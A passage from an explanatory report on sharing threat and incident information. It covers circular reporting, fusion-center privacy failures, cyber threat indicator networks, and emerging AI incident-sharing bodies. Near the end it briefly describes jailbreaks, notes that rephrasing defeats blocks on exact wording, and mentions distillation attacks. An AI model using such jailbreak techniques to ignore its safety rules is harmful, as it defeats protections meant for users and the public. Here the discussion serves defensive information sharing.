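Dismissing a report can also cause trouble. A hacker calling himself "prOF" was angry that DHS had played down the Illinois story. On November 18 he posted what appeared to be screenshots from the control system of a South Houston water plant, and said he had guessed its three-character password. DHS confirmed that it and the FBI were investigating. American water systems were vulnerable, even though no one had attacked the one in Illinois.

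A more recent case began with much stronger evidence. In July 2026 attackers hit dozens of water and wastewater utilities in Minnesota, and with so many affected, there was little doubt that the attacks were real. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) described a note from WaterISAC, the industry's information-sharing group, which linked the attacks to Iran and cited an alert from the Minnesota Fusion Center. A reader who has seen the alert, the note and the article should not count them as three sources on who carried out the attacks without knowing where each author got the information.

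### Why a repeated report proves so little

In *circular reporting*, people receive one source's claim by several routes and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The resulting error can be large.

Suppose 10,000 utilities each have a broken pump and a strange login, and hackers are responsible at 100 of them. An analyst who examines the evidence reports an attack in 80% of the real cases and 5% of the others. That makes 80 correct reports and 495 false ones, so the chance that any one report is correct is 80 in 575, or about 14%.

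Suppose a second, equally good analyst investigates each of those 575 cases separately. She confirms 64 of the 80 real attacks but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms. When both analysts report an attack, the chance that it happened is therefore 64 in 89, or about 72%.

Before any report, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. A report is 16 times as likely when there has been an attack (80%) as when there has not (5%), so by Bayes' rule one report raises the odds to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%. An independent second report multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 99. But someone who only repeats the first report will do so whether or not it is true, so the repetition multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 14%.

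Real offices often copy some reports and investigate others. Suppose the second office copies the first report half the time and investigates for itself the other half, and you can't tell which it has done. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that the report is true by only about 1.7.

| What the reader has received | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| No report | 1% |
| One report | 14% |
| The same report twice | 14% |
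| Two reports, where the second office copies half the time | 22% |
| Two independent reports | 72% |

Analysts who work honestly and separately may still not confirm each other's findings independently. Two analysts who each studied the Illinois log would have seen the Russian address without learning about the vacation, and they would probably have made the same mistake. Independent confirmation required different evidence, such as an interview with Mimlitz or an inspection of the pump.

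Counting a report twice also weakens the effect of a later correction. Suppose a team visits the site and finds nothing. Such visits find traces of 90% of real attacks and wrongly find them in 5% of other cases. A reader who had correctly put the chance of an attack at 14% should now put it below 2%. A reader who had mistaken the copy for confirmation, and so started at 72%, would still be at about 21%, which is higher than the first reader's estimate before the visit.

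The remedy is to record where each claim came from and keep that record attached when someone passes the claim on. Editors of AI incident databases need the same information when several news stories are based on one company's statement.

### When a second channel helps

A copy of a report does not help confirm it, but sending one through a second channel can keep the report from being lost. If one channel loses 5% of reports and a backup loses 20%, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will lose the same report only 1% of the time. This is the best argument for overlapping networks, and the police suspicious activity reports offer a partial test of it.

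By 2013, fusion centers could share these reports through two national systems. With *Shared Spaces*, each center kept its reports on its own server, where other centers could search and read them but not change or download them. The FBI's *eGuardian* forwarded reports to the bureau's classified system for tracking threats. The other study, GAO's *Information Sharing* (March 2013), compared the two systems and found that they did much the same job. It drew on interviews at seven fusion centers, seven FBI-led task forces and five local police agencies.

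Of the 74 centers able to share reports, 28 always sent them to both Shared Spaces and the FBI's eGuardian system, and 20 used only eGuardian. Another 23 always used Shared Spaces but decided case by case whether to add a report to eGuardian, and three never used eGuardian. So 26 centers had reports that the FBI might not see in eGuardian.

In November 2011, officials believed that more than 1,000 reports, about 5% of the nearly 20,000 then available, were in Shared Spaces but missing from eGuardian. Centers could also send reports to the FBI by phone, fax or email. A year later, the bureau and the centers had accounted for 700 to 800 of the missing reports but could not confirm that the FBI had received the other 200 to 300.

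The informal backup had therefore probably worked in most cases, but it took a year to find that out. A backup protects against a lost warning only if someone notices the loss while the warning still matters. An automatic receipt for each report would have shown within hours which ones had not arrived.

The centers had set up two systems to keep control over personal information, not for safety, and some state and local rules required that control. A center could delete a report from its own server at any time, whereas the FBI could keep a report in eGuardian for 180 days after finding no link to terrorism. The Justice Department tried to make every center use both systems but found it had no power to compel them. Money was a minor issue, since Shared Spaces had cost the federal government only about $600,000 over three years.

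Copies also make mistaken reports harder to withdraw. In February 2010 the official overseeing federal information sharing recommended that fusion centers or the FBI notify all participants when new evidence cleared someone of a suspected link to terrorism. Three years later the program still had no formal way to do this, so an analyst could keep using a report that its author no longer believed.

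The FBI eventually addressed many of the centers' objections. It kept some records for less time and let centers send it reports that other users could not see. According to GAO, eGuardian became the only platform in January 2014. This ended the problem of moving reports between two systems.

Collecting the reports in a single system did not establish whether they were any good. By October 2012 there were 27,855 reports, which had led the FBI to open more than 1,200 investigations. DHS analysts judged 69% of a sample of 3,044 reports useful or potentially useful, but they assessed whether the reports met the program's criteria and had enough detail, not what came of them. In 2017 the FBI said that it could link reports to arrests or foiled plots only by searching several computer systems by hand, and that automating the search was not a priority.

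The case for a second reporting channel is stronger when its threshold differs from the first channel's. One FBI task force told GAO that its state's fusion center had provided about 270 reports in 16 months, and that about 10% of them met the national standard for Shared Spaces. If the center had sent only those, the task force would have missed about 240 reports with a possible link to terrorism. GAO did not establish how many of those were useful.

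The watchlist reports had no such advantage, since they described the same encounters as the phone calls and arrived much later. They might have revealed an encounter that the officer forgot to call in, but the Screening Center could have found it sooner by comparing each day's database matches with its record of calls. Neither method would have caught an encounter in which the officer never checked the driver's name.

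Thresholds also protect the people named in reports. One of the seven fusion centers that GAO interviewed never gave the FBI reports below the national standard, because its privacy policy did not allow it. The FBI saw this as a gap in its information, but the policy also kept the names of people wrongly suspected by a neighbor out of federal files.

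## Privacy violations at fusion centers

A report can harm the person it describes even if nobody acts on it. Officials may record something they had no right to collect, keep it longer than they should, or lose control of who can read it. Fusion centers and the federal network that serves them have done all three, and the remedies differ. Better security, for example, doesn't remove information that officials should never have collected.

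### Drafts about lawful activity

DHS reviewers cancelled 188 of the drafts in the Senate's sample, 40 of them because of concerns about civil liberties or privacy. One draft concerned a Muslim community group's reading list, which included books by people in the government's database of known and suspected terrorists. Another reported that a US citizen would be speaking at a Muslim center, where the program consisted of a motivational talk and a lecture on positive parenting. A third described a leaflet in which the Mongols, a California motorcycle club, advised members to be polite when the police stopped them.

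DHS intelligence staff may not collect information on US persons solely to monitor activities that the Constitution protects, such as speech, worship and peaceful assembly. The term "US person" covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies and associations, so it includes a motorcycle club. Police may have good reasons to watch such a club, but those reasons do not entitle them to file everything its members write.

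The word "solely" leaves some room for argument. The official who reported the reading list could say the purpose was counterterrorism, since some of the authors were in the database. The reviewer rejected this, saying the writings were protected unless something in them planned or advocated violence or another crime. Under that test, suspicion about an author is not enough to justify reporting the book.

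Besides reports on Muslims, the investigators found reports on members of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and on people who protested against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to an NPR story carried by WUSF (2012).

The program's defenders can reasonably point out that the 40 drafts were fewer than one in 15 of those the officials submitted, and that the department's own reviewers caught them, though slowly. The centers also adopted written privacy policies, at least one of which stopped weak reports from reaching the FBI.

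However, by the time a reviewer cancels a draft, someone has already collected the information and written it down. The review also covered only what officials sent to Washington. The ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* pointed out that nobody could know how many similar reports the centers had shared locally or regionally. One local report became public because somebody leaked it.

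### The Missouri militia report

On February 20, 2009, Missouri's fusion center issued police a report called "The Modern Militia Movement" to help them recognize militia members and domestic terrorists. According to the Associated Press (2009), the report's warning signs included bumper stickers for third-party political candidates, talk of conspiracy theories such as a planned superhighway from Canada to Mexico, and subversive literature.

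Tim Neal, a veteran and former delegate to the state Republican convention, read the list and found that he matched it. His car had a sticker for Ron Paul, a congressman who had run for president. He worried that an officer who pulled him over with his family would see the sticker and approach the car frightened and armed.

Lieutenant John Hotz of the state highway patrol replied that members of such groups had shot troopers. He also said, correctly, that the report did not claim everyone who supported these candidates belonged to a militia. Even if most militia members support a certain candidate, very few of that candidate's supporters may be in a militia. But an officer at the roadside starts with a candidate's bumper sticker and has to judge how likely the driver is to be in a militia.

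Suppose one driver in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous militia. Half of those drivers have a sticker supporting a particular politician, as does one in 100 of all other drivers. Among a million drivers, about 50 militia members and 10,000 other people will have the sticker, so only about one in 200 drivers with the sticker is in a militia. Although the sticker is 50 times as common among militia members, it gives an officer very little reason to think a particular driver is one.

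The patrol's superintendent, James Keathley, withdrew the report on March 25. Noble (2009) wrote in *Missouri Highway Patrol retracts controversial report on militia activity* that a center employee had compiled the report and only the center's director had reviewed it before it went to police across the state. Keathley said he or the leaders of the public safety department would have stopped it. The same day, according to the Southeast Missourian, the Republican-led state House voted to bar the department from spending money on "political profiling". A Democratic member called the affair "much to-do about nothing".

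Officers who had read the report could still remember it after it was withdrawn. Macleod-Ball and German (2009), writing to DHS for the ACLU, asked for an investigation into who had received it and whether any agency had acted on it. Without a distribution list, nobody could determine who had received it. Even with one, it would have been hard to tell whether an agency had acted on it, because an officer who stops a car for speeding need not mention that the sticker influenced the stop.

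Keathley replaced the center's director in April (Blank, 2009). By June he had changed the rules so that he and the director of public safety would read every future report, and each report would have to focus on a criminal element. The criminal-element rule addresses the fault directly, while the review rule depends on two busy people noticing it. Keathley also told legislators that he did not know whether the center would ever produce such reports again (Blank, 2009). Ending them would have stopped the profiling, but Missouri's police would also have lost any warnings about real militia violence that the center might have written. Criticism had a similar effect at DHS before January 6, 2021.

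### Cancelled drafts and old files

The Senate investigators found that DHS had kept cancelled drafts for a year or more, including those its reviewers had stopped to protect people's rights. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned allows the record or it is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. The investigators thought DHS might have broken this law. The department would have had trouble arguing that a report on a parenting lecture was pertinent to law enforcement after its own reviewers had blocked it.

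Yet if DHS had deleted each draft when it was cancelled, the investigators could not have studied the drafts, and no outsider could have learned who wrote them or why reviewers stopped them. An agency can largely protect privacy and still allow oversight by recording the date, author and reason for each cancellation, and by keeping a copy of the draft for auditors without the names of the people it describes.

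State and local police work under a more detailed rule, 28 CFR Part 23, which applies to criminal intelligence systems funded under a federal crime-control law. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009), such a system may hold information about a person only if the information is relevant to a crime and there is *reasonable suspicion* that the person is involved in that crime. Reasonable suspicion means enough facts for a trained officer to believe there is "a reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable criminal activity. The system may not hold information about anyone's political, religious or social views unless it relates directly to such a crime.

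The rule also requires an agency to delete a record after at most five years unless someone reviews it and decides to keep it. The reviewer has to record their name, the date and the reason. NCIRC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, guidance from a US government site that trains police in the rule, says that a new address or phone number is not enough for a renewal. The agency that submitted the record has to determine that the person is still reasonably suspected of current criminal activity. The record can then stay for up to five more years, and the agency can renew it again after that.

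Gang members have less protection. Once a gang is in the system as a criminal organization, police can add a member without separate evidence against that person. If the gang's record expires, police have to remove those members or find grounds to suspect each one.

The biggest gap in Part 23 is that it does not cover unconfirmed leads, including police suspicious activity reports, so the federal limits are strictest for the people against whom police have the most evidence. A neighbor's unchecked suspicion goes into a different kind of file, and the only limits on how long it stays there may be local rules or the rules of a particular system. Part 23 also requires an agency that corrects or destroys a faulty record to tell everyone who received it. Suspicious activity reports were exempt, which helps explain why the national program had no formal way to withdraw them.

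The exemption makes sense because police need somewhere to keep a tip while they check it. If they needed reasonable suspicion first, they would throw away most tips on arrival. A short time limit would suit tips better than a high standard of suspicion. The FBI's 180-day limit in eGuardian was only a partial example because it did not cover the time spent checking.

### BlueLeaks

On June 19, 2020, the activist group Distributed Denial of Secrets published about 269 gigabytes of internal police data in a release known as BlueLeaks. The hacker collective Anonymous had obtained the files by breaking into Netsential, a web developer for fusion centers and police forces. The data came from more than 200 agencies and included over a million documents from fusion centers. Different states ran those centers under different privacy policies, but many of the centers had hired Netsential, so a single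 break-in exposed their files.

The oldest files dated from August 1996. Many were bulletins and emails rather than records about suspects, so their age does not prove that anyone broke the five-year rule. But hackers could not have stolen the old files if agencies had deleted them, and few police officers in 2020 probably still needed bulletins from the 1990s.

Some of the people in the leaked files had done nothing illegal. Officers had followed social media pages for protests after the murder of George Floyd. Hackers also obtained reports that Google had sent to a fusion center in Northern California about users of YouTube and Gmail. Most of these reports concerned threats or extremist views, but some concerned people who seemed suicidal. Google had apparently sent some of the reports to get the users help.

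Distributed Denial of Secrets tried to remove sensitive details before publishing the files. Twitter banned its account, and German authorities seized a server that held the files, but by then other people were sharing copies.

The leak also had some public benefit, because Maine legislators learned from it that their state's fusion center had kept records on people who had protested legally. An outside auditor with access to the center's files could have told them the same thing without exposing everyone else in the leaked files.

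### Exposures of the federal network

DHS shares sensitive but unclassified information through the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN). A restricted part, HSIN-Intel, holds intelligence reports for vetted government staff. On March 15, 2023, a contract developer unfamiliar with the system tried to remove a warning banner about permissions by changing the access setting from a limited group to "everyone", which opened the whole HSIN-Intel library to all HSIN users. DHS staff noticed almost eight weeks later, while studying how customers used the site.

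*Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (Wainstein, 2024) is the DHS intelligence chief's response to an internal inquiry into an error that let unauthorized users open 439 reports. They viewed the reports a total of 1,525 times, including 518 views by private-sector users and 46 by people who were not US citizens. The consequences were milder because these users could not download anything, most of the government users among them could have applied for access, and about two-fifths of the reports dealt with cybersecurity. Only 29 reports contained information on US persons, and 13 of those named individuals.

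The inquiry also uncovered an older problem with how reports were labeled. Report writers were supposed to tick a box if a report contained personal information, but reviewers found 12 reports that included names and lacked the proper label. Some staff believed that only details such as Social Security numbers counted as personal information. An attachment to one mislabeled report showed a social media post with a police officer's home address and phone numbers, and the addresses and birth dates of family members.

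DHS's privacy office at first rated the incident's impact as minimal to low. It had not looked at any of the exposed reports, because it thought only the account holders' personal information was at risk. The intelligence office's oversight officer then had two junior employees read all 439 reports, and concluded that the exposure had violated the office's rules. To address the problem with the labels, Wainstein ordered a message to staff explaining the different kinds of personal information. This might help for a while, but the person who wrote each report would still choose its label.

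In 2025 GAO found that the intelligence office had also lacked a process for finding experts elsewhere in DHS to check its draft reports before publication. Analysts said this had caused errors. The office finished a list of such experts in June 2025, too late for GAO to judge whether it worked.

In 2026 hackers broke into HSIN. According to an internal account described in TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*, automated systems raised alarms in May and analysts twice dismissed them. By the time DHS declared a breach on June 4, the intruders had had about three weeks to install backdoors, steal files of login credentials and delete logs. The network carries details of persons of interest and plans for protecting major events. As of July, investigators did not know whether the hackers had copied any of this information, and the missing logs will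 make it harder to find out. If they can't determine this, DHS will be unable to tell individuals whether their information was stolen.

DHS said the attack had affected a "legacy" unclassified system and that nothing suggested a breach of classified networks. That offers some reassurance to intelligence agencies, but not to people named in unclassified reports. Private companies and police forces at every level of government had used the network for more than two decades, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Breach of DHS Information-Sharing Network* (2026). The public learned of the breach from unnamed sources in DiMolfetta's *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (2026). In October GAO was preparing to examine the breach, and DiMolfetta's *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other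 incidents* (2026) reported that the auditors were expected to fault DHS for telling Congress late.

People who write reports can be exposed too. Later that month, the group behind BlueLeaks published internal records on more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors, according to *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* (Starks, 2026). The records reportedly came from an identity service, not a sharing network.

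### Private information in AI reports

A report on an AI incident can contain more private detail than most police files. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, and about other people who never agreed to be discussed. An AI agent's activity log can expose even more about other people. If an agent that manages someone's email deletes the wrong messages, the log may show who wrote to that person and about what. Those correspondents did nothing wrong and may not know that an AI system was reading their mail.

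An engineer looking for a fault usually needs the order of the agent's actions, not the correspondents' names, so the developer can replace the names before sharing the log. Removing names is harder in a misuse report, which is useless to the police unless it identifies the user, but the report can still separate the user from everyone else in the conversation. Part 23 systems already make a similar distinction. According to NCIRC, police may add a non-suspect's name to a suspect's record if it helps identify the suspect or the crime, but they must label it as carrying no criminal connotation.

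Reviewers at AI companies could also repeat Missouri's mistake. Some dangerous people ask how militias recruit or want a summary of an extremist's book, but so do many more students, journalists and worried parents. Company reviewers should apply the test the DHS reviewer used for the reading list, and be able to point to a plan, a threat or a call for violence in the conversation, not just to its subject.

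If the reviewer decides against telling anyone, the company still has the conversation and perhaps a note that the user seemed dangerous, much as DHS still had its cancelled drafts. Deleting both immediately would protect the user, but a second reviewer who saw another worrying conversation a month later would not know about the first. Keeping them forever would leave a file of rejected suspicions that hackers could steal or lawyers could demand. A sensible compromise would be to delete them after some months unless a named person gives a reason to keep them, though the fusion centers' experience doesn't show how many months would be best.

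A shared database of AI incidents would add the risk that BlueLeaks exposed, since one break-in could reveal reports from many companies. Some reports might also describe how to make a model do something dangerous, and attackers could use that information until the developer fixed the fault. The receiving body should not rely on companies' labels to identify sensitive reports. Software can search each report for names, addresses and phone numbers before anyone shares it. A simple search would probably have flagged the police officer's home address that a DHS author overlooked.

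## Sharing cyber threat information between companies and government

A report about a computer attack mostly describes machines, so it raises fewer privacy problems than a fusion center's report about a motorist. Software can also use the report without a person reading it. If one bank reports that an internet address is sending malicious software, another bank's firewall can block that address within seconds. The United States has had networks for this kind of sharing since the late 1990s, and researchers have measured what passes through such networks more closely than they have measured fusion centers.

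### From one company's attack to another's defense

These networks mainly share *threat indicators*, which are technical signs of an attack. An indicator may be an internet address, a web domain or a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents.

Suppose a bank employee opens an email attachment and her computer starts contacting an unfamiliar address. The bank's security staff disconnect the computer and record the address, the sender's domain and the attachment's fingerprint. They remove the employee's name and any customer details, mark how widely others may share the information, and send it to the bank's *information sharing and analysis center*, or ISAC. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes an ISAC as a hub for the owners and operators of one kind of infrastructure, such as water, finance or health care.

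Analysts at the center compare the indicators with earlier reports, remove the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and send the indicators to other members. A second bank loads them into its firewall and email filter, which block anything that matches. Its staff can also search their old logs for the same address, in case the attackers had already reached them.

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) handles much of this sharing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, started the free service in 2016. A participant's software sends indicators to CISA in a standard format, and CISA's software passes them to federal agencies, companies, state governments and foreign partners. CISA has to ask a company's permission before telling other federal agencies who supplied an indicator.

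Automatic blocking also spreads mistakes quickly. A file's fingerprint matches only that file, so blocking it rarely hurts anyone, but an attacker can avoid the block by changing one character of the file. Blocking an internet address stops more attacks, but only until the attacker switches to another, and the next person to use the old address may be harmless. Recipients therefore need to know when somebody saw the address and what it was doing. An undated address may be out of date, like the 1990s bulletins in the BlueLeaks files, and a firewall may still be blocking it.

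### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

In September 2024 the DHS inspector general published an audit of AIS, which found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% (The Record, *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*). The inspector general's follow-up, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives figures for every year.

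| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of participants fell by half in 2021, a year before the number of indicators collapsed. Indicators fell by only 18% in 2021, and the collapse in 2022 came with a net loss of just 15 participants.

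Nearly all of the drop came from one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators and stopped because of security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. The auditors did not name the agency or specify the concerns. Without that agency's indicators, the 2021 total would have been about 0.9 million, close to the total for 2022.

The loss of participants is harder to explain. The auditors blamed it partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping members. In May 2022 CISA stopped promoting AIS without saying why, and the auditors tried but failed to interview its senior leaders about the decision. One major organization discovered the service only through its own research. The pause may have prevented CISA from replacing the members it lost, but it can't explain most of the departures, which had happened by the end of 2021.

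Members may also have left because the indicators were not very useful to them. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had already found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of its threat information in 2019 and 2020, even though the service grew in those years. None of these audits shows how many members left for that reason.

The volume of indicators shared through AIS had almost recovered by 2024, again because of one participant. A cybersecurity platform joined in March and began passing on its customers' indicators, adding more than 4 million to the collection open to all participants and more than 4 million to the federal one. These made up 89% of the first collection and 83% of the second. The yearly total adds the collections together, so if the platform sent the same indicators to both, they were counted twice. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have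 been below 2.3 million.

CISA told the auditors that AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Its value for money depends on how many attacks the indicators stopped, which a count of indicators doesn't measure. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views on the service, and the ten who replied, all from the private sector, said it was useful. The other 125 may have been too busy to reply, or they may not have found the service useful.

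### Why members free-ride

A company that receives other companies' threat indicators benefits whether or not it sends any of its own. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled the economics of this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, so every firm is better off if they all share. But without some reward or penalty, each firm does better by taking information and giving none.

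A simplified version shows why. Two banks each need $1 million worth of protection. If a bank shares what it learns, half of its security spending also protects the other bank. Each bank knows whether the other shares before setting its own budget, and buys only the protection it still needs.

| | Bank B shares | Bank B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A shares** | A spends $667,000; B spends $667,000 | A spends $1,000,000; B spends $500,000 |
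| **Bank A withholds** | A spends $500,000; B spends $1,000,000 | A spends $1,000,000; B spends $1,000,000 |

If Bank B shares, Bank A saves $167,000 by withholding. If Bank B withholds, Bank A has to spend $1 million whether or not it shares, but by withholding it avoids the work of writing reports. Bank B has the same incentives, so both withhold, and each spends $333,000 more than if both had shared.

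Real banks deal with each other for years, and a group that knows its members can expel one that never contributes. Expelling a member is easier in an ISAC than in a free government service that wants as many participants as possible. The concentration of AIS data in one or two contributors is what a free-riding model would predict, but it doesn't prove that the others are free-riding. A small water utility may send nothing because it has nobody who could recognize an attack.

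One remedy is to require members to contribute, as the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, does. But a requirement based on volume could work like the DHS quotas, with members sending whatever is easiest to collect, such as old internet addresses.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding competition to the model. Their two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then compete on price. Customers prefer a more secure firm, but a firm that shares risks losing customers if its weaknesses become known. In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other, whereas Gordon and colleagues found that firms receiving shared information spend less on security. Sharing is also worth more to large firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes.

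That last result is surprising because close rivals seem to have the most to lose by helping each other. It depends on the assumption that better security attracts customers and eases the pressure to cut prices. Where customers can't tell which firm is more secure, much of the gain disappears. Both papers model what rational firms would do, and neither tests its predictions against an actual ISAC. They are more useful for identifying what a sharing network needs in order to work than for predicting whether a particular one will succeed.

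### How good the shared data are

A network that shares a lot of information is still of little use if it shares the wrong information. Security companies and volunteers publish lists of indicators, called *feeds*, which researchers can compare. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) followed 55 public and commercial feeds for almost eight months from December 2017. Of these, 47 listed internet addresses and eight listed fingerprints of malicious files. The study measured how much each feed contained, how much of that appeared in no other feed, how quickly new threats were added, and how accurate and complete the feed was.

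One test of the feeds' completeness used a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses. A computer that tries to contact many of these addresses is probably scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. All the scanning feeds together listed no more than a few percent of the computers that the telescope detected. Some of the unlisted computers may have belonged to harmless researchers, but that is still a very small share for lists meant to identify scanners.

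Feeds advertised as covering the same kind of threat had little in common, and bigger feeds were not necessarily faster. Li and colleagues looked for false positives by searching the feeds for addresses that cannot carry traffic and for addresses belonging to popular websites and content-delivery networks, which store copies of many companies' web pages. Most feeds contained few such addresses, but several listed some that belonged to content-delivery networks. A company that automatically blocked one of these could cut its staff off from thousands of ordinary websites.

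Paying for a feed does not solve the problem. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared indicators from two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average, which is long enough for an attacker to change addresses many times.

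A small overlap suggests that both vendors miss most indicators. If each vendor lists 1,000 indicators for a group and 40 appear on both lists, the first vendor has found 4% of the second's. If they search independently, the first has probably found about 4% of all the group's indicators, which would number around 25,000. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The coverage estimate is too low if the vendors watch different customers in different countries, because their lists would then overlap less than chance predicts. Even so, coverage would have to be several times higher than estimated before a buyer could safely rely on one vendor.

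The low overlap at least means that the vendors can't simply have been copying each other. As with repeated police bulletins, entries that do appear in several feeds may be independent findings or copies of a single report.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. The interviewees worried less about missed threats than about their analysts' time, and they preferred a small number of well-explained indicators to a larger set that somebody would have to sort through.

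*Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a network in which anyone could help. More than 4,000 volunteers tried to identify web domains that criminals were using to exploit the pandemic. The coalition checked each suggested domain with VirusTotal, which collects results from many security products, and published it on a blocklist only if enough of those products had flagged it.

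This kept false positives low, but it also excluded many of the volunteers' discoveries, because few products have flagged a malicious domain when it is new. The blocklist filled up with ordinary phishing sites from existing industry sources, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains were related to COVID-19.

The few COVID-19 domains were the most valuable part of the list. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 58.4% of all the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of the COVID-19 domains. The rest were new, and the volunteers could probably have supplied more if the check had let them through. The coalition could have published the unconfirmed domains on a separate list, for people to investigate rather than for firewalls to block. An AI incident database that accepts only events already reported by reputable newspapers has the same weakness, because its readers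 could have found those events without it.

### Legal protection for companies that share

A company's lawyers may object to sharing threat indicators even when its engineers want to. An indicator can reveal to customers, regulators or competitors' lawyers that the company has been hacked. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to remove that objection. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the law shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the government or each other. According to Inside Privacy, shared information is also exempt from public-records requests, and a company does not lose legal privileges by sharing it.

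The Act is a narrow *safe harbor*, a legal promise that an honest report will not be used, or not fully used, to punish the reporter. It covers only the sharing itself, so a hospital that sends an indicator to its ISAC is protected from lawsuits over sending it, but patients can still sue the hospital for leaving their records unprotected. Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and the protection is for organizations, whereas the aviation system lets individual pilots report confidentially.

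The Act's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Congress has since let it lapse and revived it for short periods, most recently until December 11, 2026. According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long extension to include limits on how officials may press social media companies to remove posts. The Trump administration and 35 business groups want the Act renewed.

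Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the Act's long-term authority expired, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. His own members had already committed themselves to sharing, so they are the companies least likely to stop. AIS lost two-thirds of its participants while the Act was fully in force, which suggests that legal protection isn't enough to sustain a network.

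It is less clear how well the Act covers AI. Daniel thought its definitions could be interpreted to cover much of what companies need to share, but he wanted Congress to add newer threats such as *distillation attacks*, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The Act was written for attacks on computers, so if a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and no attacker is involved, the hospital would have trouble calling its report a threat indicator.

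### Sharing networks for AI

Information about an attack on an AI model is also harder to use automatically. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. A developer can block the exact wording, but an attacker can rephrase it, much as an attacker can alter a file to change its fingerprint. So a developer that receives a report usually has to understand how the jailbreak works and test its own models against it.

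MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, launched AI Incident Sharing with a group of companies in October 2024. The program extends ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of ways to attack AI systems. A company can report an attack on an AI system or an accident involving one, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing the report to other contributors. The arrangement resembles an ISAC because the organization that handles the reports neither regulates nor competes with its members.

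The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, announced in March 2025 that all its members, which then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their safeguards, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities. Gal-Or and Ghose's model suggests that these companies should gain a lot from sharing, since they are large and sell similar products. The agreement doesn't include a hospital or small software company that builds on the members' AI models, even though it may be the first to see something go wrong.

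MITRE publishes case studies in ATLAS, and the forum has published a list of the kinds of information its members agreed to exchange. Neither appears to have released a count of the reports sent through its confidential channel, or evidence of how often recipients acted on them. The case studies are a poor substitute for a count because some describe researchers' exercises. Keeping the content of reports secret is reasonable, but publishing totals would reveal little of it. The DHS inspector general published yearly totals for AIS that showed its decline without disclosing any of the indicators.

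The US government's work on a dedicated AI center has moved slowly. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DHS to set up an AI-ISAC with help from the Commerce Department and the White House. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen told Nextgov that the plan for the center was still "a pre-decisional memo", with no launch date.

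Andersen said that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT-ISAC, the existing center for technology companies, argued for building on such groups. A hospital whose AI system is attacked already has a health ISAC whose staff understand hospitals. An AI-ISAC would be better placed to notice that a bank and a power company had reported the same flaw in the same model. If the hospital has to report to both, someone must match the two reports.

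In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, including the many that AI systems now find. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities, but it gave no figures. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not say which AI developers were taking part, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

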